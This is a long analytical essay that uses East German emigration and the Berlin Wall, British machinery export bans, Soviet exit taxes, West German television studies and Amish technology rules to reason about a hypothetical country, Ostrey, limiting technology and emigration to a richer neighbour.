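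The emigrants were unusually well educated. In a West German survey from 1971, 61% of them had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of local West Germans, and more of them were white-collar workers, civil servants or self-employed. The survey didn't compare them with the people who stayed in the East, but the East had a larger working class than the West even in the 1920s, so that gap was probably at least as wide. Time's *The Bone in Russia's Throat* counted more than 16,000 engineers who had left since 1954, and 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets in six years. The head of the Soviet zone's statistical office said the zone had acted "like a sieve, holding back the aged, sick and single".

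East Germany's population fell only from about 18.4 million in 1950 to 17.1 million in 1961, because births exceeded deaths and about half a million people moved in. A state can survive losing 7% of its people in eleven years, but the loss of so many young and trained people was more dangerous, and planners warned that it threatened the country's industrial programme.

Emigration also sorted people by their opinions. East Germans who left before 1961 later wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did, and Becker and colleagues think those who stayed were probably more receptive to communism. This is one reason they doubt that communist rule caused every later difference between East and West Germans. Another is that the East already leaned left before communist rule. In December 1924 the Communists won about 10% of the vote there and 5% in the West.

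The government tried milder measures first. It closed the long border with West Germany in 1952, and in 1957 it introduced severe penalties for "flight from the republic". But according to Country Studies, anyone could still reach West Berlin by public transport and fly out from there. About 30,000 people left in July 1961 alone, many of them hurrying because they feared this last gap would soon close. Some might otherwise have stayed for years.

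### What the Wall achieved and what it cost

On 13 August 1961 East Germany began to wall off West Berlin, and the Wall worked as a way of keeping people in for 28 years. About 200,000 people left in 1960. From 1962 to 1988 the government let out an average of 25,000 a year, and authorised departures outnumbered illegal ones by more than five to one.

At least 140 people died at the Wall, 101 of them while trying to flee, according to the Berlin Wall Foundation's *Victims at the Berlin Wall*. The foundation estimates that the whole border system, including the inner-German border and the Baltic Sea, killed about 650 people, though historians dispute the count. East Germany also jailed about 110,000 people for political crimes between 1960 and 1989. Prosecutors charged an estimated 40 to 75% of them, or between 44,000 and 82,000 people, at least partly with trying to emigrate.

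The border troops numbered about 40,000, and German History in Documents and Images' *Patrolling the Inner-German Border (1971)* calls the cost of guarding the border for decades a tremendous burden on the economy. A proportionate force in Ostrey would need about 7,000 people, compared with its 9,000 doctors. Even so, the Wall may have paid for itself in narrow economic terms, because it kept in well over 100,000 people a year who would otherwise have left.

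The damage to East Germany's reputation is harder to measure. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy told a crowd in West Berlin that democracy was imperfect but had never had to put up a wall to keep its people in, and the East German government never found a good reply. The historian Stefan Wolle joked that East Germany was not a state with a border but a border with a state. Hertle and Sälter quote the joke in *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze*, then call the Wall a condition of the country's existence.

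### Letting the troublemakers go

East Germany still used emigration to get rid of critics. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, studied 540 files on East Berliners who applied to leave, each open at some point in the 1980s. Active opponents of the government were more likely to get permission, but also more likely to face surveillance or prison for applying. Michel and colleagues think the government punished them so that people wouldn't become opponents just to get to the West, and years of harassment deterred all but the most determined.

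Pensioners got out fairly easily, but professionals did not. One official wrote that losing a doctor or nurse "infringes in major ways on the quality of life of sick citizens". Ostrey's health minister could sincerely say the same.

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany lent it a billion marks, then a second billion, partly in return for easier travel and emigration. The East German government also hoped to get rid of its opponents all at once by letting them leave. But people who saw a neighbour leave wanted to leave too, and first-time applications to emigrate rose from about 10,000 a year to nearly 58,000 in 1984. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, a study of crime after this reform, finds that ordinary crime fell and stayed lower, while attempts to cross the border illegally rose sharply in later years. Migration researchers describe the same pattern in open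 countries, where emigrants help their friends and relatives to follow.

### How Hungary opened the way out

The Wall depended on East Germany's allies to block other routes west. East Germans could take holidays in communist Hungary, which had agreed to send them back if they tried to go further. In May 1989 Hungary began taking down its fence along the Austrian border, and on 11 September it let East Germans cross freely. Tens of thousands left that way within weeks, and others climbed into the West German embassy in Prague. In early October East Germany also closed its border with Czechoslovakia, which stopped even people who only wanted a holiday.

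All this leaving strengthened protest at home, although under Hirschman's original theory it should have weakened it. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, describes how flight and mass demonstrations combined to bring down the government. For most of the state's history the two had worked against each other, because each wave of departures took people who might have led an opposition. Earlier emigrants had mostly slipped away quietly, but in 1989 everyone could see the crowds leaving. Those who stayed could therefore see how many others were unhappy and how little the government could do about it.

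The essay *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* quotes his account of the change in Leipzig, where people waiting for exit permits gathered outside a church and chanted "We want out". On 4 September one person shouted back "I'm staying here", and a week later a whole crowd took it up. Activists later told Hirschman that the reply was partly a threat that the government would not get rid of them. The two groups distrusted each other at first but eventually marched together. In Dresden, a crowd that had been trying to board trains to the West turned into a protest with elected spokesmen in five days.

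The older effect persisted, though. Michel and colleagues cite evidence that places with more emigration during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. Emigration probably still thinned out local opposition groups, while the sight of people leaving encouraged others across the country.

On 9 November the government tried to save its system by making travel easier but keeping a slow application process. Crowds went to the Wall, mistakenly believing they could already cross, and the guards gave way. About 340,000 people left during 1989, and in October 1990 East Germany joined the West. Hungary's decision was only one cause, since the Soviet Union also declined to send troops, the economy was failing, and consumers had complaints that went well beyond travel. But the order of events suggests how easily an exit restriction can fail when it depends on neighbouring countries' cooperation. If Ostrey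 closed its border with Calder, it would have to close every other border too, or persuade each neighbour to send emigrants back.

Emigration in the 1950s sorted the people who would stay from those who would not, but this did not save East Germany either. Most of the young people protesting in 1989 had grown up behind the Wall, without the chance to leave that their parents' generation had.

### British artisans and machines

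Britain tried a much milder policy. From 1718 it punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and a worker abroad who ignored a warning to come home could lose his property in Britain. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery and of tools for making metal goods, glass, paper and pottery. In 1799 Parliament extended the recruiting ban to cover coal miners.

Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from Board of Trade records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island within about a year. Another emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, arrived in Boston with his cutlery tools, and the customs officers wondered whether he had sworn a false oath to get them out. He quoted a satirical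 poem saying that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short essay on Jeremy's research, reports that heavy machines were harder to hide, but smugglers loaded them at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. It also describes how the important knowledge moved from individual craftsmen to small teams and then into machine tools, while policy lagged behind. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept some limits on machinery exports, with a system of licences, until 1843.

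Britain was trying to protect a secret, so one emigrant like Slater could defeat the law. Ostrey's engineers would take nothing to Calder that Calder lacked. Ostrey fears losing the people themselves, so a law that kept nine surgeons in ten would largely succeed. The British failure is therefore less discouraging for Ostrey than it looks, although it suggests that a free country without passports or a large police force will struggle to keep anyone determined to leave.

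### Charging people to leave

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants who had degrees for their education. The fee could come to several years' wages, and it fell mainly on Jews, who made up a large share of those trying to leave. Soviet officials defended it as repayment for training the state had provided free, but critics abroad saw it as a ransom.

Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik answered the tax with an amendment that denied normal tariffs and trade credits to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal sum for it. The Soviet Union stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment. It became law in January 1975, and the Soviet government rejected the trade deal that came with it. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, then rose to 51,000 in 1979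 before collapsing in the early 1980s. The threat seems to have ended the tax, but it is much harder to argue that the law itself increased emigration. Either way, an exit restriction had given a richer partner a reason to use its leverage, as happened again when West Germany lent East Germany money in 1983.

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a gentler version in the 1970s. Skilled emigrants from poor countries would pay an extra tax on their new incomes, perhaps 10% for ten years. The rich host country would collect it, and the money would go to poorer countries. If an engineer quadrupled her salary by moving from Ostrey to Calder, ten years of the tax would add up to four years of her old salary. In many cases that would more than cover the cost of her training, and she would still be far better off for having moved. No country has adopted the plan. Host countries had little reason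 to collect a tax for other countries, and Calder would have no more reason to do so.

Rich democracies tax people who leave, but usually on their wealth. The United States treats some wealthy people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they owned the day before. Germany taxes the unrealised gains of emigrants who own at least 1% of a company, and Norway tightened its rules in 2024 after a number of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland. These taxes collect what the country could have claimed if the owner had stayed and sold. They would help Ostrey with savers who take their capital to Calder, but a young surgeon with no shares would pay nothing.

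### Passports and AI researchers

China appears to have started limiting travel by some people who work on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. Other reports that spring said that staff at the AI company DeepSeek had handed in their passports.

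It is too early to judge the effect, and the government has published no rules or figures that outsiders could check. Like Britain, China wants to stay ahead in a technology. But a modern state can cancel a passport in seconds, whereas the Board of Trade had to rely on customs officers to spot a craftsman in a crowd. Michel and colleagues find that about two thirds of autocracies have recently used exit visas, no-travel lists or similar controls. The controls may have other drawbacks, such as Chinese researchers already abroad deciding that it is safer not to come home.

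### The right to leave

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone may leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this a treaty obligation. States may limit the right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. East Germany joined the covenant in 1973, but its border guards continued to shoot people trying to leave. After reunification, German courts convicted some of the guards and several of the leaders responsible, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of three leaders.

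A defender of limits would begin with "the rights of others". If the only surgeon in a district leaves, patients whose taxes paid for the surgeon's training may die. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), the philosopher Gillian Brock argues that a poor but legitimate government may require graduates to serve for a short time, or tax them when they leave. Michael Blake, who wrote the other half of the book, replies that other people's need for someone's talents doesn't give a state the right to conscript them.

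The case for limits is stronger in war. Ukraine has stopped most men of fighting age from leaving since Russia's invasion in 2022. *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* defends this by arguing that people will not join a common defence if they suspect that everyone else is about to run, but admits that East Germany said something similar. The same reasoning can apply in peacetime. Suppose every doctor in Ostrey would most like to work in a fully staffed hospital at home, but would choose Calder over a ward with half its staff missing. They may all leave because each expects the others to, and a binding promise to stay would then make every one of them better off.

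One objection to this is that people who need a wall to keep them under a rule no longer consent to it. I think this is mostly right, but leaving doesn't always mean dissent. An engineer may vote for Ostrey's rule all her life and still go to Calder for four times the pay. The government therefore can't learn from emigration alone which of its people have turned against the rule, though it can learn this from a vote, provided that those who lose are free to leave. Once the border closes, the losers have to live under a rule they rejected, and the government can no longer learn anything from people staying.

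Promises do better than walls on this test because the people bound by them have agreed to them, whereas a child born in Ostrey has not agreed to stay. A student might, for example, accept free medical training in return for ten years' work. Medical students in Singapore already make a similar bargain, for about five years' work.

### Could Ostrey keep its border open?

Ostrey could also let some doctors leave and train others to replace them. It has 9,000 doctors, and if each worked for 35 years, it would need about 260 new ones a year. The table shows how many it would need if some left every year, with and without a bond that kept new doctors for their first ten years.

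| Share of free doctors who leave each year | New doctors needed, no bond | New doctors needed, ten-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 260 |
| 5% | 540 | 370 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 600 |

If 5% of its doctors left each year, Ostrey would have to train 280 extra doctors a year. At $300,000 each, this would cost about $28 a year per resident. East Germany's losses were roughly similar. Around 1960 it had more than 20,000 doctors, dentists and vets, and about 850 of them, or 4%, left each year. If only doctors had been leaving, more medical schools would have cost far less than the Wall.

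At 20%, with an open border and no bond, Ostrey would have to train nearly one in twenty of its young people as doctors, most of whom would soon be working in Calder. It would need engineers and teachers as well. In the table, a bond cuts the number of doctors it must train by two thirds, but this assumes that doctors don't all leave as soon as their ten years are up, and that students will still sign. Some students would go straight to a medical school in Calder instead.

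A bond would be most useful if Calder's demand for skilled people were strong but temporary, as it might be shortly before machines could do all their work. Doctors who had signed would stay while demand was highest, and Calder might no longer be hiring by the time they were free to leave.

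## How much did Western goods and television weaken the Soviet bloc?

The Wall kept most East Germans from leaving, but West German television still reached East Germany every evening. Many scholars and politicians believe that such glimpses of Western life did much to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) collects several versions of this claim. The political scientist Dankwart Rustow wrote in 1990 that West German television constantly invited East Germans to compare living standards, which undermined their belief that their government had a right to rule. Laurence Whitehead thought that messages from the West had made democracy unavoidable, whatever political leaders did.

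The rest of the Soviet bloc, like East Germany, wanted more technology than it had, so its history is evidence about cultural pull but not about how people come to abandon a restraint they chose. Communist leaders had also promised to overtake the West economically. In 1958 Walter Ulbricht, then East Germany's leader, announced that its people would consume more per head than West Germans by the end of 1961, but by then he had built the Berlin Wall. Ostrey's government never promised to make its people as rich as Calder's, so it has less to explain when they turn out poorer.

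### Shops that took only Western money

By 1989 nearly every East German household had a television, but fewer than half had a colour set, and only about one in six had a telephone. There were 237 cars for every 1,000 people, roughly half the West German figure, and buyers usually waited more than ten years for a new Trabant, a small, smoky car. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) calls the East German economy the most advanced in the Soviet bloc but decrepit by Western standards. East Germans lived better than Poles or Russians, but they mostly compared themselves with West Germans.

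East Germans could see some of the goods they were missing at the Intershops. These state-owned shops sold Western coffee, chocolate and jeans for Western currency, which East Germans could legally own from 1974 and which many got from relatives in the West. The government needed the currency, but people learned from the shops that their own money could not buy the best goods. The shops also reversed the official system of rewards, because a nurse with an aunt in Hamburg could buy things there while a loyal party official who had to avoid Western contacts could not. Erich Honecker, Ulbricht's successor, acknowledged the problem in 1977 and said that the shops would not accompany socialism for ever, but they outlasted his government.

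That same year, world coffee prices soared, and the government tried to save money by replacing its cheapest coffee with a blend that was about half rye, peas and other substitutes. People complained so much that it dropped the blend. Honecker's government seems to have concluded that it could not ask East Germans to go without.

### Borrowing to keep people content

Instead, the East German government borrowed from the West. It spent the money on machinery and animal feed as well as consumer goods, and Bursztyn and Cantoni attribute the debt to the effort to keep living standards high. In 1982, after Poland and Romania had failed to pay their creditors on time, Western banks almost stopped lending to the bloc. West German loans in 1983 and 1984 reassured the banks. Around the same time, East Germany removed the automatic guns from its western border and let more people emigrate. It also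 burned more of its own brown coal so that it could export oil products to help pay the interest, and the coal smoke filled industrial towns.

In a report dated 30 October 1989, Gerhard Schürer, the head of state planning, told the party leadership that East Germany owed the West 49 billion marks. To stop the debt from growing, he wrote, the government would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30% the following year, which would make the country ungovernable. His figure was much too high because he had not counted reserves that a secretive trading department held abroad. West Germany's central bank later put the net debt at about 20 billion marks. But the leaders believed Schürer's figure. Egon Krenz, who had just replaced Honecker, took it to Moscow on 1 November. Mikhail Gorbachev was astonished and asked whether the numbers were right.

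A week later the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered East Germany aid on a new scale if the ruling party gave up its monopoly on power and allowed free elections. East Germany's debt had given Kohl leverage, as the Choctaw's debts had given Jefferson leverage to ask for land. The Wall opened the next day because of the confusion over travel rules, before anyone could negotiate. Lending may also have influenced Hungary, which had the most debt per head in the bloc. West Germany promised the country about a billion marks in credit around the time Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, although Hungary's prime minister denied that the credit was payment for doing so.

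So the government ran up its debt partly because it feared what people would do if they fell too far behind the West. Was that fear justified?

### The "valley of the clueless"

West German television did not reach all of East Germany. Hills blocked the signal to most of the Dresden district in the south-east, and a corner of the north-east was too far from the transmitters. About a tenth of the population lived in these areas, and other East Germans called the region around Dresden the "valley of the clueless". This created a natural experiment, because something close to chance determined who could watch. People had not chosen where to live based on their politics, and they could hardly move to get better reception. Housing was so scarce that the average East German moved to another county once in 64 years.

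Kern and Hainmueller used a survey that East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research carried out between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Wall opened. The institute questioned 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly students, apprentices and young workers, with an average age of 23. They filled out unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, which gave them some reason to answer honestly. In the Dresden district, 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts, where 65% said they watched every day.

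Viewers and non-viewers supported the government to almost the same degree. This comparison could easily mislead, because people who disliked the government may have tried harder to get a signal. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared the districts instead. The simplest version of their method is

effect of watching = (support with reception − support without) ÷ (share watching with reception − share watching without).

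About 98% of people in the districts with reception watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points. When asked on a four-point scale whether they felt closely attached to East Germany, people with reception scored about 0.14 points higher. Dividing 0.14 by 0.66 gives the effect of watching, about 0.2 points, as if one viewer in five had moved up a step from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". Results for belief in Marxism–Leninism and for approval of how the government used its power were similar. After adjusting for age, sex and social background, Kern and Hainmueller concluded that West German television raised support for the government by 11 to 15%.

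They think the main reason was entertainment. Watching Western television raised young people's satisfaction with their free time by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have put some of them off the West by showing them unemployment and crime, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Emigration figures give the argument some support. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without Western television reception had about 6.0 new applications to leave per 1,000 people each year, compared with 2.8 in those with at least partial reception. The pattern is weaker across the country. Dresden had the highest rate of the eight districts in 1988, at 16.4 per 1,000, but East Berlin, where people could watch Western television whenever they liked, came second with 11.8. Schwerin, which also had reception, had a rate of only 2.4.

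East German officials noticed the same thing. Residents of the small town of Weissenberg had illegally put up a satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials begged their superiors to let it stay. They reported that people had become much more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The officials had an obvious motive for saying so, but the leadership was receptive, and in August 1988 it lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes. That November, apparently more afraid of Soviet reformers than of Western television, it banned *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine. NZPA-Reuter's *Glasnost passing East Germany by* reported in December that the leaders had taken a hard line against Soviet media because they were nervous about glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness.

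The survey may instead reflect resentment of the government among people in Dresden, who knew what their relatives in Leipzig were watching and couldn't watch it themselves. If so, the result is itself a sign of cultural pull, since people wanted Western television enough to think worse of a state that did not provide it. On either reading, Ostrey would probably gain nothing by jamming Calder's series.

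### Wanting more without spending more

The same survey also asked young people how much they wanted a house, land or an expensive car. *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen* (Hyll and Schneider, 2013) estimates that watching West German television daily instead of never raised the chance of having high material ambitions from 9% to 14%. It finds no such gap between regions in a survey from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western programmes.

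This looks like the envy Rustow described, yet it comes from the same people Kern and Hainmueller found to be more supportive of their government. The two results are compatible because television gave high ambitions to only about five more people in every hundred, and people can want a better car without blaming the state for their lack of one. Hyll and Schneider expect people to become less satisfied with their lives when their ambitions rise faster than their incomes, but for most young East Germans in 1988, the pleasure of watching seems to have outweighed any frustration.

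If Western television had created a strong unmet desire for goods, viewers should have spent heavily once they could. Bursztyn and Cantoni tested this with official spending surveys of 9,305 East German households in 1993 and 11,794 in 1998. Households in areas that had received Western television before 1990 did not earn more, save less or borrow more than other households. The 1993 figures rule out a rise in total spending of more than about 2%.

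West German television did change which goods people bought. In the 1980s it carried a little under twenty minutes of advertising a day, almost three of them for products such as shampoo and toothpaste. In 1993, households that had been able to see the advertisements spent about 4.4% more on such products than households that had not. By 1998 the difference was gone. Bursztyn and Cantoni admit that an effect on total spending could have appeared and faded before 1993, and that some families may have been unable to borrow as much as they wanted. Still, thirty years of seeing Western plenty on television had remarkably little effect on how people spent their money.

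Western television also had effects that might matter more to a society over several generations. Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, found that it made East Germans more likely to think that success depends on effort rather than luck, and that this effect lasted for up to ten years after reunification. Hartmann and Bernini, in *Mixed Signals from the West*, found that people from areas with reception had 0.41 fewer years of education in 1990. They suggest that viewers had less patience with schools that taught socialist values along with everything else. In other research, Hartmann found that West German reports on pollution made viewers more worried about it and could make them more likely to join environmental groups. Bönisch and Hyll found that Western television lowered the birth rate, as summarised by Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017) in *Media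 content's role in the making of a democrat*.

None of these changes would bring down a government in a given year, but fewer births and less interest in school are serious problems for a community that depends on raising its own next generation.

### Television, relatives and protest

In the autumn of 1989, West German television showed East Germans their own demonstrations, which the East German news first ignored and then denounced. Viewers could learn that thousands had marched in Leipzig and gone home unharmed. One might expect more protest where people could watch these broadcasts.

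Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, used police and secret police records to test whether West German television affected protest in East Germany. They describe the work in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They counted 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990 and compared counties with and without reception, allowing for more than twenty other differences. They found that television made no difference to how likely a county was to see protests, either before or after the Wall opened, or when they looked only at each county's first protest. Dresden, the largest city without reception, was one of the first to protest.

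Western visitors seem to have had more influence than Western television. In 1972 East Germany agreed to let more West Germans visit family and friends, and made the procedure especially simple in districts near the border. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compared districts just inside this border zone with districts just outside it. Those inside received 13.5% more visitors. In 1989 they had 25% more days of protest, and in March 1990 the former ruling party's share of the vote was 9.6% lower there. Before 1972 the two groups had been similar in votes, protests and party membership. Both could watch West German television, so television cannot explain the difference.

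A quarter more protest seems a large effect for an eighth more visitors, so the exact figure may not hold up. But an older case also suggests that personal contact helped protest spread. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff's *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes* found no evidence that broadcasts from a US-run radio station in West Berlin spread the East German uprising of June 1953, although both sides in the Cold War credited or blamed the station for it. The paper concludes that ties between friends, relatives and workmates probably spread the revolt.

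Judging by East Germany, the cousins Ostrey's teenagers visit in Calder will influence them more than the television series they watch. A cousin can say what she earns, what her rent is and whether she is afraid of losing her job, whereas a soap opera shows a rich family in a distant place.

### What a map of television reception cannot show

These studies compare East Germans who could watch Western television with East Germans who could not, but both groups knew about the West. Families in Dresden, for example, got letters and parcels from West German relatives, shopped in Intershops, listened to Western radio and met Western tourists on holiday in Hungary. Suppose that knowing about Western life cut support for the government by 20 percentage points in every district, and that television then restored 3 points by keeping viewers entertained. A comparison of districts would show only the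 3-point gain, because the 20-point loss would be the same in all of them.

It would also miss anything the government did for the whole country. If the leaders borrowed money to import coffee because they feared envious viewers in Leipzig, people in Dresden also got the coffee and shared the debt.

The attitude survey covers mainly young people and ends before the crisis began. Most of the studies rely heavily on Dresden, so they could all be wrong if Dresden was unusual in some way that nobody measured. But Kern and Hainmueller got similar results from a 1984 survey and from 167 people in Greifswald, in the north-east, which makes this less likely.

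### Other explanations for 1989

The bloc also had economic problems that Western goods and television did not cause. By American estimates, Soviet growth had slowed from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 2% in the early 1980s, and in 1986 the price of oil, the main Soviet export, fell by half. But economic failure alone rarely brings down a communist government. Cuba and North Korea survived much deeper slumps in the 1990s. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had paid off nearly all the country's foreign debt by early 1989 by rationing food and heating, but he still lost power that December. The effects of slow growth are also hard to separate from those of cultural pull, because slow growth looks much worse to people who know how their neighbours live.

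Nationalism was the stronger force in much of the region. Solidarity, the Polish trade union that became a national movement, had about ten million members in 1981, many of whom believed Moscow had forced their government on Poland. In August 1989 perhaps two million Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians joined hands in a line across their three republics to demand independence from the Soviet Union. The American Prospect (2012) describes the revolutions of 1989 as a wave in which people copied protests that had worked elsewhere. The example of defeating a communist government came from Warsaw and Budapest at least as much as from the West. National pride would be more likely to protect Ostrey's rule, because its people made the rule themselves.

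In *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution by Jan Gross, the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishment brought about its own collapse, and that organised opposition was tiny almost everywhere except Poland. The rulers had justified socialism as better than capitalism, but after 1945 ordinary workers in capitalist countries got cars, homes and holidays. The rulers knew this best, because they travelled and read secret reports. They borrowed from the West to hide the gap, could not repay the loans, and lost confidence in the system they were defending.

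Memoirs offer some support for Kotkin's theory. Gorbachev recalled coming home from trips to Western Europe in the 1970s and wondering why Soviet people lived worse. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's first president, visited a Houston supermarket in September 1989 and wrote that the full shelves made him despair for his people. But politicians write memoirs to explain themselves, and Yeltsin had fallen out with the Soviet leadership two years before that visit. Gorbachev wanted to repair socialism rather than abolish it, and Honecker seems to have believed in it until he died. Kotkin's theory fits the events well, but it is much harder to test because nobody surveyed the party leaders as the youth institute surveyed apprentices.

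Soviet troops had put down revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany, and Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. His reforms and Solidarity were essential conditions for what happened in East Germany, according to an interview published by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation. China shows what might have happened if he had used the soldiers. In June 1989 its army killed hundreds of people, possibly more, to end the protests in Beijing, and the Communist Party still rules, although the population knows well how Americans live.

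Gorbachev avoided force partly out of personal conviction, but Soviet dependence on Western loans and grain had been making force riskier for years. In December 1981, when the communists seemed close to losing control of Poland, the Soviet leadership decided not to invade. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, warned his colleagues that Western economic and political sanctions would be very hard on the Soviet Union.

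### Frightened rulers and free voters

East Germans had been watching Western television since the 1960s, so cultural pull does not explain why communism fell in 1989 rather than ten years earlier or later. Gorbachev's decision not to intervene and the examples set by Poland and Hungary explain the timing much better. There is also no sign that watching Western television led people to protest.

The pull acted more strongly on the rulers. They measured themselves against West Germany, borrowed to keep up, and gave their main rival a say in their affairs. Many of them overestimated the danger. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) quotes a member of the Stasi, the secret police, who said that it had feared the people more than they had reason to fear it. The television studies suggest that the Stasi did overestimate the danger, at least from young viewers.

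Once the Wall was open, ordinary people's wish to live like West Germans mattered a great deal. Many opposition organisers wanted a reformed socialist East Germany, but crowds in early 1990 chanted that if the West German mark came to them they would stay, and if it did not they would go to it. Stegmann reports that on 18 March about three quarters of voters chose parties that supported reunification. East Germany adopted the West German mark in July and was fully absorbed into West Germany in October.

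That election is a closer parallel to Ostrey than the protests are, because Ostrey's voters are already free to choose. In a dictatorship, the share of young people who want something may rise from 9% to 14% without changing anything for years. If 52% of Ostrey's voters support its rule, losing five in every hundred voters would be enough to end it at the next election. But most East Germans had never had the chance to vote for the system they were voting out, and they had waited a long time to remove it.

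## How have the Amish kept limits on technology inside a rich country?

The Amish are a Christian group whose ancestors began moving from Europe to Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. They travel by horse and buggy, speak a German dialect at home and refuse many of the machines their neighbours own. No border separates them from the rest of the country, and anyone who wants a car can buy one in the next town. Young Amish people face a choice similar to the one East Germans made in March 1990, when they voted to join the West. But each Amish person decides individually, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and about 85% choose to stay.

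The Amish population is also growing fast. *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from the Young Center, a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, about 103,000 more than in 2017. In 1900 there were only about 5,000, according to Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*.

### How a district decides

Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, makes its own rules about technology. These rules form the Ordnung, which most districts never write down. According to the Young Center's *Regulations*, the Old Order Amish, the main branch, may not own cars, televisions or personal computers, take electricity from the public grid, or go to high school. No national body can overrule a district, but districts pay attention to neighbouring districts because they want to stay on good terms.

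Someone usually starts using a new device before the community has ruled on it. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, gave UnHerd the example of a man who is tired of axes and switches to a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but he has broken no rule. Twice a year, before communion, the members review the Ordnung and may then discuss whether they want chainsaws.

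The historian Steven Nolt, who wrote *The Amish* (2013) with Donald Kraybill and Karen Johnson-Weiner, says that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote at these meetings, and a bishop cannot decide for the church. But the bishop controls the agenda, and can delay a ruling or ignore something that is quietly spreading. People who want a change must justify it. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt explains that an experiment may go on for months or years before the district accepts it or asks people to stop.

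The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to their community. Wetmore's article *Amish Technology* (2007), which Peaceful Societies summarises, uses the buggy as an example. Buggies all go at 10 or 12 miles an hour and look much alike, so nobody can show off in one or easily spend the evening in a distant town. They also mark the Amish as different, which Wetmore thinks is a separate purpose of the rules.

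Many Amish rules forbid owning a technology but allow its use. An Amish man may hire a driver with a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights that she would not install at home. Nolt argues that this is consistent, because people who have to ask or pay someone else give up some control and stay dependent on others. In business, the distinction can look more like a loophole, since a company may operate well outside the Ordnung if non-Amish partners hold 51% of it. Still, being able to hire a driver probably helps the Amish rule on cars last, just as Europe's ban on planting modified crops has lasted partly because farmers can buy the imported grain.

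Amish rules on technology are strictest where children are. Most Amish schools have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes have somewhat more, and a builder working for outsiders may use power tools that the church would forbid in a home workshop.

### The telephone

In the early 1900s some Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones. After repeated quarrels over gossip spread on the lines, the households all disconnected their phones in 1910. But a telephone was useful for calling a doctor or a feed merchant, so families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2011) describes a Maryland farmer who shares a landline with two other families, two minutes' walk from his house. Businesses gradually moved their phones closer to the workshop. Some Amish advertisements still give a best time to call,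 such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner will be standing by the phone.

Building contractors began using mobile phones in the early 1990s because new housing sites had no landlines. Many districts might have accepted phones that only made calls. But after 2007 the phones could also connect to the internet, which the church had already rejected, and they fitted in a pocket. One Amish businessman told a group of young people in 2014 that the danger was privacy, because the community cannot help a person choose well if nobody can see what that person is choosing.

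Some districts then found a substitute for the mobile phone. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work every day. Ministers there encouraged the "black-box phone", an ordinary desk telephone wired to a mobile network adapter and powered from a car's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts or go online, and everyone in the van can hear the call. In parts of Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, Nolt found districts whose members had given up their mobile phones in return for permission to use a similar device.

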